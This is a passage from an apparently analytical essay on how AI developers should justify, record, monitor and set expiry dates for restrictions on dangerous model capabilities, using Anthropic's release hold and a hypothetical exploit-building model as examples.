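| The six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days (to dangerous capabilities) |

The training delay gains so little time in this model because the rest of the company's research continues. It may still be worthwhile for its stated purpose, since six weeks is long enough to make weights harder to steal.

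Others doubt that outsiders could confirm any delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company had already told investors about a delay in October. It says the hold on releases covers only some newer models, and notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to WPXI, the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. An index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them, so the rise doesn't prove the pause was a marketing exercise.

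By the five tests, Anthropic's hold on releases is better than the June directive in two respects. The company has given a specific reason, and people can keep using the models they already have. But outsiders can't examine the evidence, nobody can appeal, and the hold has no end date, only the goal of being "better at flagging misuse". Anthropic could improve the hold considerably by publishing its target detection rate and letting its embedded evaluators confirm when it reaches that rate.

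### What to record when the decision is made

A later reviewer can't tell whether a decision worked without knowing what the decision-maker expected. Those predictions should therefore be on record before the restriction starts, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. The example entries below are for a hypothetical model that builds exploits.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| AI capability and version | Builds exploits for compiled programs without expert help, version of 1 March |
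| Evidence | Attacked 8 of 10 simulated networks successfully, compared with 1 for the best open model |
| Alternatives | General access with filters, at three times the estimated risk |
| Who decided | A committee of seven, of whom five own company shares |
| Expected cost | 2,000 honest applicants refused |
| What would change the decision | An open model that attacks 5 of the 10 networks, or repairs on 80% of exposed systems |
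| Expiry and appeal | 1 July, with an outside panel that answers appeals within 14 days |

The decision-maker should publish as much of this as possible. It may have to withhold the details of a test, but it can almost always publish the expiry date and the panel's address.

### Signs that a restriction is too tight or too loose

| Sign | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Most appeals succeed | Too tight | Whether only the strongest applicants appeal |
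| Defenders switch to open models | Too tight | Whether they left because of the price |
| An open model matches the restricted one | Too tight | Whether attackers can afford to run it |
| Investigators trace attacks to approved users | Too loose | Whether the attackers needed the model |
| A bypass yields something no other public model can do | Too loose | Whether it works on real targets |

In June, both sides were arguing about the last of these signs. Anthropic's claim that other public models could do the same thing was the right kind of reply, and an independent laboratory could probably have tested it within days.

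A lack of reported misuse is harder to interpret, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. If *n* incidents occur and the provider detects each one independently with probability *d*, the chance that it detects none is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. With 20 incidents, a provider that detects 5% of misuse has a 36% chance of detecting none, while one that detects 20% has about a 1% chance. So a provider that wants to relax a restriction because no misuse has been reported should first measure its detection rate, for example by having testers stage harmless imitations of attacks.

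Some signs should trigger a change automatically. If a recipient's password is stolen, the provider should suspend the account at once and investigate afterwards. Most other signs need only trigger a review within a fixed period, such as 14 days. Recipients, rejected applicants and outside researchers should also be able to start a review, because the original decision-maker has little reason to look for its own mistakes.

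Tightening restrictions needs to be faster than loosening them, since an attack can do permanent damage and a short delay usually can't. But each alarm then adds a restriction and nothing removes it. Expiry dates correct for this.

### How an expiry date works

A restriction usually loses value as other models catch up. Suppose one prevents $3 million of harm a month at first, this figure halves every three months, and the restriction costs honest users $1 million a month throughout. After *t* months, the restriction is worth keeping only while

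3 × (1/2)^(*t*/3) > 1

which is true for about the first 4.8 months. If the restriction ends then, its total benefit exceeds its total cost by about $3.9 million. If it continues for a full year, the difference shrinks to about $0.2 million, because the later months cancel out nearly everything the early ones achieved.

Nobody will know these figures exactly, but the time by which open models lag gives a rough guide. In cybersecurity the lag was as short as four months in mid-2026, so four months would be a reasonable first time limit for a restriction on AI's ability to find software flaws. An emergency order based on unwritten evidence should expire much sooner, perhaps after 14 days.

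The rules also have to specify what happens if nobody acts by the expiry date. Hosted access to a flaw-finding model should widen to the next group of users, because the provider can narrow it again if something goes wrong. Widening access by default would be reckless for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, as would publishing any model's weights by default. In those cases the restriction should stay in force, but the decision should pass from the developer to an independent body, so that the developer can't keep a monopoly by missing a deadline.

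To keep restrictions from being renewed out of habit, the decision-maker should have to run new tests before each renewal, compare the results with the original predictions and reply publicly to the main objections. People who did not make the first decision should carry out the review. If they renew the restriction, users need to hear about it well before it was due to end, since a clinic that expected access in July may have postponed other protection until then.
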